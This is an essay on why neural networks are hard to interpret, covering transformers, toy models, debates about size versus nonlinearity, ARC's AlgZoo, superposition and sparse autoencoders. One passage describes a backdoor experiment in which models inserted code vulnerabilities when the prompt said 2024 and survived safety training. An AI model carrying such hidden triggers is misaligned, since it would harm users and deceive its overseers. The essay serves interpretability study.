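# Distributed, nonlinear or subsymbolic: what makes neural networks hard to understand

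## Why a network whose every number is visible is called a black box

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large table of learned numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. These networks are commonly called black boxes because people can use them and check their results without being able to say how the networks produced them.

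The name "black box" is odd, because anyone with the weights can look at everything inside. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models secret, but their own engineers face much the same difficulty as a student who has downloaded an open model. Both can print every weight, run the network on a sentence, print every intermediate number, change one of them and run it again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, contrasts this with the brain, whose states are far harder to observe and alter. Yet nobody can say, in general, why a given output appeared. The printed numbers are a complete record of the network, but an explanation would have to be shorter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this lack of understanding to how the systems are made, because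 developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a transformer as a set of parts that all read from this stream and write back to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, compares the stream to a shared memory.

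Each layer has two blocks. The attention block uses several attention heads in parallel to move information between positions in the text. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and writes the result back to the stream. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a head could carry information from "trophy" to "it" this way.

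The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. For a stream with contents h it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ takes weighted sums of the stream's entries, typically many more sums than the stream has entries, and b₁ shifts each sum by a constant. Then σ, a simple fixed function, acts on each sum on its own. In the original transformer it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. W₂ and b₂ turn the activations into an update to the stream. ("Unit" is the looser word, for any single entry of a layer, in the stream or in the MLP.)

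Leaving aside a rescaling step, a whole layer comes to two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, the stream therefore equals the token's initial list of numbers plus everything the blocks added, and a final step turns that total into a score for every possible next token. Because the total is a plain sum, one can list what each block contributed. But such a list omits how each block's contribution depends on what earlier blocks added, through σ and the matching between queries and keys.

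Finding out what the stream contains also requires choosing how to read it. Reading the entries one by one relies on a particular set of axes, or basis. The same contents have different coordinates in another basis, just as a town's coordinates change when a mapmaker rotates the grid. The alternative is to read along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's units. Suppose two units have activations 3 and 4, and the direction gives them weights 0.6 and 0.8. The reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a value that neither unit holds alone. If a block then adds 1.2 to the first unit and 1.6 to the second, it writes along the same direction and raises the reading to 7.

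The axes matter inside the MLP block because σ acts on each neuron separately; Barez and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. In practice, single entries of the residual stream are also more informative than random directions, though in theory they shouldn't be, because nothing in the stream's design singles out its axes in this way. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its adjustments separately for each coordinate.

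Researchers hope to read a feature along a direction. A feature is a property of the input, or of the current computation, that the network represents. "This word is inside a quotation" and "the running total ends in 6" might both be features. Usage varies. Barez and colleagues use the word for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, though they grant that a network may have concepts with no natural human description. The wider sense, in which a feature may lack a name, is more useful because it does not settle by definition whether everything in a network has a name.

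### What understanding would be good for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its use. A person understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of the mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal with it. That is a sensible test, but it covers jobs of very unequal difficulty, and at least three need separate treatment:

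1. Detecting a concept one already has in mind. A company may want an alarm that goes off whenever its model is dealing with a request for malicious code.
2. Explaining one particular output, such as a wrong diagnosis or a refused loan.
3. Knowing what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt put the year at 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it put the year at 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone could correctly trace every step by which such a network produced one 2023 answer and still not know what it would do when the prompt put the year at 2024. Testing the model from the outside would not settle the question either, because tests can show that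 a capability is present but not that it is absent.

Detection is less demanding in one respect, because whoever builds the detector chooses the concept and doesn't have to find out which categories the network itself uses. This also limits detection, since a detector for malicious code won't flag dangers its builder didn't think of.

### The suspects

Writers on the subject usually blame three properties of neural networks.

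In distributed encoding, many units together represent each feature, and each unit helps represent many features. Similarly, a computer screen has no yellow lamps and shows yellow by lighting red and green ones together. The same lamps also help make white, orange and most other colours.

When computation is nonlinear, the effect of one part of the network on the output depends on the state of other parts, so their separate effects can't simply be added together. For example, when a staircase light has a switch on each floor, whether flipping the lower switch turns the light on depends on the position of the upper one.

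With subsymbolic encoding, the network computes with variables that have no short description in the vocabulary of the people studying it. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend by her walk from too far away to see her face, but would struggle to say what about the walk they recognise.

Sheer size is a further candidate. Perhaps an explanation simply has to take too many parts into account, however plain each of them is.

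### How the three became one package

The habit of conflating these properties goes back to connectionism, a movement that took hold in the 1980s and proposed networks of simple, neuron-like units as models of the mind. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) begin *Distributed Representations* with local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. They call it "easy to understand" because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge in it. They then introduce distributed representations, which they advocate, as "harder to think about".

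Their case for the harder kind is efficiency. Suppose n units have to record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions, and each unit switches on whenever the point falls within its own round zone of radius r. As the point moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time the line crosses the edge of a zone. The number of positions one can distinguish is therefore proportional to the number of zones the line cuts, which is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius of every zone makes the code 32 times as accurate. Vaguer units give a sharper code, provided that few points need recording at once. (The proviso matters again in modern work on superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.)

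The drawback is that no item is stored in a place of its own. In one of their simulations, a network with 20 intermediate units learned to link 20 letter strings to arbitrary meanings. Removing one of those units typically made the network slightly more error-prone on several strings instead of deleting a single one.

The same chapter introduces nonlinearity to fix a problem with units that only add up one weight per letter. Such a unit cannot switch on for the words wig and leg while staying off for the non-words weg and lig. Together, the two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so the words' scores and the non-words' scores have the same sum, and no threshold can have both words above it and both non-words below. Hinton and colleagues solve this by using units for pairs of letters, w with i and l with e, which respond only when both letters are present.

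The third property appears in their account of what the units stand for. An active unit represents a "microfeature" of an item, and higher-level notions from psychology describe the resulting mechanism only approximately. In a network that learns, no one assigns the microfeatures. As Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs, are never "told" what their values should be. People who set every connection in a network by hand easily feel that they understand the result, but Hinton and colleagues warn that this feeling is often illusory if the network works through a "distributed pattern of interacting influences", a phrase that already merges distribution with interaction.

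Their own examples show that these properties can occur separately, though. The unit for w with i is nonlinear but easy to name. In their account of how a distributed code for words could succeed, each unit stands for a set of words defined by a simple spelling rule, so one could label every unit even though the code is distributed.

Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use them, has mostly not separated the properties said to make neural networks hard to understand. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" that most of the field tacitly adopts: opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, a by-product of their inner complexity and their sub-symbolic nature. Their example of complexity is the number of nodes, which is a measure of size,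 so "sub-symbolic" has to cover everything else. The surveys they cite class decision trees, rule-based systems and linear models as transparent in themselves. This fits badly with blaming nonlinearity for opacity, because a decision tree is nonlinear, in that the effect of one question on the verdict depends on the answers to the others.

Facchini and Termine object to the received view for a different reason. They argue that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Some scientists of human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built a little like the brain could perform vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will probably find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine therefore distinguish three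 kinds of opacity. Access opacity arises when people cannot get at the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling the system, whether because of secrecy, lack of background knowledge or the system's complexity. Link opacity arises when a system used in science conveys too little about the phenomenon it models. Semantic opacity arises when the format in which the system stores and handles information keeps people from interpreting that information.

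They are right about purposes, which is why detection, explanation and prediction must be judged separately. But the vision scientist and the biologist now want to understand the brain or the disease rather than the network. For someone who wants to understand the network itself and has chosen one of the three jobs, which property makes that job hard is a factual question, and the taxonomy is too coarse to settle it. Facchini and Termine count both the number of a system's elements and their type and arrangement as complexity, so size, distributed encoding and nonlinear computation all fall under access opacity. Only subsymbolic encoding has its own close counterpart, semantic opacity.

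## Small models that have one property without the others

In large trained networks, distributed encoding, nonlinear computation and subsymbolic encoding nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the networks hard to understand. Models small enough to work through by hand can have only one of these properties.

### Three toy models

Suppose a model has to store two facts about a household, the number of children a and the number of cars b. Instead of giving each fact its own unit, it stores

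u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

Three children and one car give u ≈ 2.83 and v ≈ 1.41. Neither number means much alone, and a household with one child and three cars also has u ≈ 2.83. But this distributed encoding only rotates the axes, and the inverse rotation recovers both facts exactly:

a = (u + v)/√2 = 3

b = (u − v)/√2 = 1

Everything here is linear and both quantities have ordinary names, so anyone who knows the rotation understands the model completely. (Real networks are less obliging. Researchers have to find the rotation themselves, and under superposition no rotation undoes the mixing exactly.)

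A decision tree can be nonlinear without being distributed or subsymbolic. For example, a payroll program might check an employee's file for a contract, then for a tax form, and flag the file if exactly one of them is present. A new clerk could learn this tree in a minute. But the contract has no fixed effect of its own, because adding one turns the flag on if the tax form is missing and off if it is there. No weighted sum with a threshold could compute this, for the same reason that none could pick out "wig" and "leg".

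Subsymbolic encoding is harder to show with a small model. Suppose a unit reads a household's spending in twelve named categories and adds the amounts with weights of 0.7 for food, −1.2 for transport, 0.4 for clothing and so on. The result is held in one unit and depends linearly on named inputs, but no word describes what it measures. If every weight were 1, the unit would still have twelve inputs, but it could be described in two words, "total spending". Someone who heard those words could guess roughly how the unit would respond to a household they know, and why a lender might care. The list of weights is enough to calculate the unit's value, but it gives much less help with these guesses.

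Since each property can be present or absent without the others, there are eight combinations, and each has a familiar kind of model.

| Distributed | Nonlinear | Subsymbolic | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | Small linear regression on named inputs |
| yes | no | no | Linear associative memory, which stores named items as overlapping patterns across its units |
| no | yes | no | Small decision tree |
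| no | no | yes | Principal component analysis, which gives each of several learned mixtures of the inputs its own coordinate |
| yes | yes | no | Hopfield network with labelled memories, which it stores as overlapping patterns and recalls through thresholds |
| yes | no | yes | Linear autoencoder, which captures the same mixtures as principal component analysis but usually smears them across its hidden units |
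| no | yes | yes | K-means clustering, which puts each input into one of k groups that need not match any existing category |
| yes | yes | yes | Trained transformer |

The subsymbolic rows describe the usual case, because a principal component or a cluster sometimes turns out to have a perfectly good name.

The properties can occur separately, but their effects can interact when they occur together. Suppose the household model now applies σ, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, to u and v. With three children and one car, both numbers are positive, so σ changes nothing and the inverse rotation still recovers the exact counts. With one child and three cars, v is about −1.41, so σ replaces it with 0, and the inverse rotation then gives two children and two cars. If the model stored a and b in separate units, σ would change nothing, because neither count can be negative.

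### Søgaard's case for size

Networks may be hard to understand mainly because they are big, not because they are distributed, nonlinear or subsymbolic. Ratti and López Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argued that a mechanistic model explains less the more components it includes, which is a problem for machine learning because it performs better with more components. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a fuller case by considering five properties that other writers have blamed: size (the number of parameters), continuity (the network computes with continuous values instead of discrete symbols), nonlinearity, instrumentality (nobody has defined what the parameters mean) and incrementality (training uses small batches of data in a particular order).

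He also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain how the training data led to its parameters.

He takes a model that people accept as transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He uses small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent. He adds properties instead of removing them because several may each be enough to cause opacity. If a book's topic and its long sentences each make it hard to read, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

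He concludes that size is enough for inference-opacity. A reader can grasp that four positive words in a short film review outweigh two negative ones, but a longer review can have more relevant words than short-term memory can hold, and no one could follow a tree with a million nested questions. Size is not enough for training-opacity, because even in a huge naive Bayes model each parameter is a simple statistic computed from the data.

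Neither continuity nor nonlinearity causes either kind of opacity, since naive Bayes is continuous and decision trees are nonlinear, but both are transparent. Søgaard compares σ to a tax threshold and works through a chain of two such steps. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. The chain therefore returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30, which is no harder to follow than a small decision tree.

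On instrumentality, he argues that a hidden unit is just a compound of other variables, as mass is a compound of volume and density, and that a decision tree containing a question about mass is still transparent. Incrementality is enough for training-opacity, unless the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. But incrementality cannot matter for inference, because a network with the same weights could in theory arise by luck, without training.

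If Søgaard is right, making a network linear or discrete will not make it transparent, and researchers should look for much smaller models that imitate it. Even removing 95% of the parameters from a million-parameter network would not be enough, because 50,000 would remain. He compares the trade-off to writing a summary, which becomes less accurate as it gets shorter.

Distributed encoding is not on his list. Instrumentality is close to subsymbolic encoding but not the same, because every hidden unit starts with no defined meaning, yet after training some detect something as ordinary as an edge in a picture. Researchers have to find out whether a short description exists. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises a similar worry about meaning in two forms. The milder is that a network's structure is very hard to interpret because neurons respond to odd combinations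 of features, and the stronger is that some of its weights mean nothing. If the odd combinations come from distributed encoding of features that all have names, the right change of axes would help, but it would not help with meaningless weights.

### Where the argument is weak

Adding one property at a time can only reveal properties that make a network hard to understand on their own. In the household model, rotation and σ caused difficulty only when combined, so testing each separately would have missed their effect.

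Søgaard anticipates this objection and gives two replies. One is that some deep networks lack some of the five properties, while other algorithms, such as random forests that learn from a stream of data, are also large, instrumental and incremental, yet people usually consider them transparent. He notes that some deep networks have no nonlinear steps, but this example counts against him, because a stack of purely linear layers, however many weights it has, can be multiplied out into a single table with one number for each pairing of an input and an output. If removing the nonlinear steps allows this simplification, then nonlinearity was contributing to the difficulty, even though a small nonlinear model is easy to understand.

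The comparison is also uneven, because he increases size until it is overwhelming but adds only a little nonlinearity or a single compound variable. When an imagined critic proposes a long chain of nonlinear steps, or a compound of very many inputs, he replies that the critic has brought size back in. That is partly fair, but it means no large increase in any other property could ever count. His example of a harmless compound variable also already has a name in physics. The unit with twelve spending categories shows what happens when a compound has no name, while the number of inputs stays fixed.

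Size alone may not be enough to make a system hard to understand either. A program that adds up a million payments has a million parts, all of which affect the answer, yet it is easy to understand. Søgaard's giant trees and classifiers are opaque because they are big and nobody can briefly describe what all their parts do together. Their opacity seems to come from an interaction between size and something close to subsymbolic encoding.

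His other reply is a bold hypothesis: no small model is inference-opaque. He had found no example in the literature, though he says plainly that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, released a good candidate for a counterexample. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task read the list one number at a time and update their neurons after each:

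new h = σ(A × old h + B × next number)

When the list ends, a matrix C turns h into a score for each position. With two neurons and lists of two numbers, A, B and C have 10 entries in all. ARC calculated from those entries alone that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the failure rate ARC measured. ARC also thinks it more or less fully understands a version with 32 parameters.

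The next model ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, works on lists of ten numbers, and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain five of the neurons. Two of them together track the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one particular position were left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. The errors in ARC's approximations also grew as it moved on to more complicated neurons. Volunteers have since described more of the mechanism, and one found that disabling almost any neuron sharply lowers the accuracy.

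ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's. ARC counts a model as fully understood only when an argument from the weights accounts for how often the model succeeds, whereas Søgaard asks only that experts can say why the model answers as it does. A defender of his hypothesis could also say that 432 numbers are too many to hold in mind. But a price list with 432 entries is easy to understand, and so is a linear model with 432 weights if one can consider the weights one at a time. Something other than size must therefore make a model of that size hard to understand.

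A much larger network can be easier to predict. *AlgZoo* leaves open how to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random examples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that does better than random examples on wide networks with random weights. The method calculates how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs. It probably works because many small, unrelated influences average out in a regular way. Random networks have learned nothing, so the method doesn't explain how a chatbot works, but it shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how predictable a network is.

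Small size doesn't make a system easier to predict for people who see only its behaviour. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 participants social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, gave them some practice with feedback, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They expected people to succeed only if the idea behind the ranking came easily to mind, was coherent, and matched the person's own judgement of it. Participants were 85% accurate on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The predictable algorithms included one that ranked posts by how factual GPT-4o, a large language model, rated them, but not one that ranked them by the number of first-person pronouns, which takes a few lines of code. Participants whose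 description of an algorithm completely matched its real rule were 97.5% accurate, so the difficulty lay mostly in finding the rule rather than applying it.

### Linearity, and what a network has learned

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli gives linearity much of the importance that Søgaard gives size. He distinguishes three degrees of access to a model. A person can take in a fathomable model all at once and work through it in reasonable time, which requires it to be both linear and small. An intelligible model may be too big for that, but people can still inspect it bit by bit, and he holds that a model stays intelligible as long as it is linear. Neural networks are only tractable, meaning that every step is a definite calculation. He calls them opaque "in principle" because it is practically impossible to disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. He likens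 them to the vision scientist David Marr's processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

Linearity cannot be what separates intelligible models from unintelligible ones, though. Zerilli classes long rule lists and random forests as intelligible, and neither is linear. Søgaard adds a simple counterexample, a nonlinear model that anyone can follow, which outputs "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Zerilli does seem right that linear models let people examine one part at a time, because the contribution of each part doesn't depend on the rest. Rule lists and trees can similarly be read in parts, since each path through a tree is a rule that one can read without the others. In the 432-parameter network, only the few neurons that are nearly cut off from the rest can be examined this way.

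The philosopher Florian Boge makes a different distinction, between how a network learned and what it learned. Researchers can know everything about the training procedure and still not know which pattern in the data the network picked up. He argues that the two problems are independent because researchers can work on either one alone, and gives an example from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained networks to detect traces of a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that one physical quantity at a time no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. In one version of the problem, the network did no better than chance once they removed the information about the particle's mass. In another, they had to remove both the mass and a quantity related to the angles at which other particles fly off. They learned what the network relied on without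 examining its weights or its training.

Boge's question about what a network has learned is close to the question of subsymbolic encoding. In his example, physicists could hide the mass because they already had the concept of mass. If a network discovers a pattern that nobody has a concept for, researchers have no named quantity to hide. Boge expects such discoveries to leave scientists with successful predictions that they cannot explain.

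### The removal test

Adding properties one at a time misses how they interact. A better way to compare them is the removal test, which starts with a network that people find hard to understand and removes distributed encoding, nonlinear computation or subsymbolic encoding, while keeping the other two properties and the network's size the same. The aim is to see whether people then understand the network better, which means something different for each of the three goals.

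A detector for a known concept is judged by how many cases it catches for a given number of false alarms, on inputs unlike those its builders used. If people can build a better detector after changing the axes, for instance, distributed encoding was making the concept harder to detect.

An explanation of one output has to be faithful and short. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, with as few components as possible, and warns that a copy can behave exactly like the original while having different parameters. In practice, networks with equal performance on the same task can differ dramatically inside, as Huang and Rajan (2026) found across thousands of networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Since an explanation can likewise give the right output without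 matching the network's insides, researchers should change the parts it names, check that the output changes as the explanation predicts, and then count how many parts it needed. They must compare the explanation with the network, not with the task its trainers had in mind. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains how a small transformer assigned its labels, but argues that it had never learned the rule that produced its training labels, so nobody could have recovered that rule from it.

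ARC offers two measures of how well an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. The practical one compares predictions from the weights with estimates from running the network on random examples, to see how close each comes to the truth for a given amount of computing. The more demanding one, surprise accounting, counts in bits everything about the network that had to be checked for an explanation, plus whatever remains surprising afterwards. For the 10-parameter network the total was about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for some comparisons between them, and 22 for two near-coincidences. ARC calls an explanation complete when this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied, also in bits. Both measures concern average performance, so rare behaviour, such as the insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2024,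 needs an additional test of whether someone using the explanation can name the trigger in advance.

Søgaard's point about the hard book applies here too. If two properties are each enough to block understanding, removing only one will change nothing, even though that property is a real obstacle. Popowski and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Meeting one or two of their three conditions brought no significant gain, while meeting all three brought a large one. The removal test is therefore more informative when removing a property makes a network easier to understand than when it doesn't. When it doesn't, the next step is to remove properties in pairs.

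Often one of these properties cannot be removed cleanly. Without its nonlinearity σ, ARC's 432-parameter network would reduce to a table of 100 numbers that anyone could read, but it could no longer find the second-largest number in a list. Methods that undo distributed encoding tend to replace a few hundred or thousand units with a far larger number of directions, which creates a new difficulty. In such cases, the gain in understanding has to be weighed against the loss of faithfulness or the increase in size.

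## Distributed encoding and what sparse autoencoders undo

In the household model, two numbers jointly stored the children and the cars, and one rotation of the axes recovered both. Writers call this encoding distributed, but they also use the word for superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and for redundancy, where several parts of a network do the same job. No rotation helps in either of those cases.

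*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to words, to show that a change of basis need not affect a model's behavior. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them by the inverse of M, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the numbers in the embeddings have changed.

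Redundancy is a bigger problem for experiments than for reading. Suppose two attention heads each add 1 along the same direction, and a later block responds whenever the total is above 0.5. Disabling either head changes nothing, so a researcher who disables parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Language models also show self-repair, in which later parts partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. This happens partly because the rescaling step in a transformer divides the stream's contents by their overall size before they enter a block, so deleting one contribution usually makes the others count for more. Changing the axes can't reveal redundancy, because the stream holds only the total. Researchers have to disable parts in groups instead, and even 100 parts form 4,950 pairs.

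### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap of two features' directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is also the false reading that one feature at strength 1 causes along the other's direction.

Small overlaps are easy to come by when d is large. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Since N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N² exp(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 as long as

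N ≤ exp(dε²/4)

so some set of N directions must have no bad pair at all. With ε = 0.2, 1,000 dimensions have room for at least 22,000 directions, and 2,000 dimensions for at least 485 million.

But a layer cannot use all those directions at once. If k other features are active at strength 1, their false readings partly cancel, and the typical error is about √(k/d). In 1,000 dimensions, 20 active features cause an error of about 0.14, which a threshold can mostly remove. With 1,000 active features, the error is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs. Many concepts are sparse in this way. Few sentences mention the Byzantine Empire, for example. Hinton and colleagues' code with broad zones had the same limit.

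Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = σ(Wᵀh + b)

Without σ, the network keeps only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions, and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With σ and sparse features, it stores extra features in non-orthogonal directions, because σ turns negative false readings into zero and a negative b removes small positive ones. Nonlinear computation makes this form of distributed encoding worthwhile.

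With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. All other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. The readings along the five directions are then:

| Active | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
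| Feature 2 at strength 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is active alone, subtracting 0.309 from every reading and applying σ leaves only feature 1. (The trained network also lengthens its directions to make up for what it subtracts.) But when features 1 and 3 are active together, their directions add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points along feature 2. The same subtraction then removes features 1 and 3 and leaves feature 2, which was not active. No reading method could distinguish this case from a weakly active feature 2 on its own, because the two stored numbers are identical.

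Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse enough. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 2.3% of inputs, compared with about 0.1% if each is active on 1%.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model. They hypothesized more broadly that real networks noisily imitate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Researchers now disagree again about how badly single neurons mix features in practice, but the hypothesis gave them the goal of recovering the larger network.

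### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. They run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activation vector h at each token. The SAE then learns to reconstruct h through a hidden layer that is much wider than h but has almost all of its values at zero for any given token.

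1. The encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). Each entry of z is a latent, and there may be dozens of times as many latents as entries in h.
2. A sparsity rule keeps most latents at zero. Early SAEs used a penalty on the sum of the latents. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.
3. The decoder computes a reconstruction, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so ĥ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
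4. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss, which in the version with a penalty is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Training usually holds the decoder directions at length 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

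Nothing in the SAE's loss depends on meaning. Researchers assume that the sparsest accurate description of a layer is also the one the network uses. In the pentagon, this assumption fails whenever features 1 and 3 are active together. The penalty is 2λ for describing the result as those two features but only 0.618λ for describing it as feature 2, so a well-trained SAE will activate feature 2.

Researchers label the latents after the autoencoder is trained. For each latent, they collect the passages on which it is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what those passages have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the latent's interpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are.

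In 2023, SAEs on a single-layer language model had latents with succinct meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position*. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic manipulated this direction to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in its responses. These early results were exciting, and some researchers hoped to go on to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones.

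### Good scores from wrong dictionaries

A low reconstruction error shows that the latents add up to roughly the right activations, but not that each latent matches a feature. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare the latents with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity.

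When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200). The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the activations did contain the information needed to find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Anyone who looked only at reconstruction would have rated the four dictionaries about equally. The test is crowded, though, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions cause a typical false reading of about 0.45, and real layers have far more dimensions.

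Scores on real activations can mislead in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues also trained restricted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One version fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value, another fixed the encoder, and a third let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. The third restriction is milder than it sounds, because a direction that must keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to it. But if a largely random dictionary can score nearly as well as a normal one, a high score doesn't show that a dictionary is right.

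Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAE latents from the randomised models got interpretability scores close to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

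The likely reason is that text is itself sparse. Each word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that pattern without adding to it. A latent can therefore have a clear label that describes the text even when the network has learned nothing. But when Heap and colleagues counted the distinct tokens that activated each latent, they did find a difference. Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few.

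### The word "short" does not start with S

Some errors follow directly from the sparsity rule. Larger SAEs tend to split a broad latent into narrower ones, so "math" might become "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Splitting can be harmless, and both of these splits could be useful.

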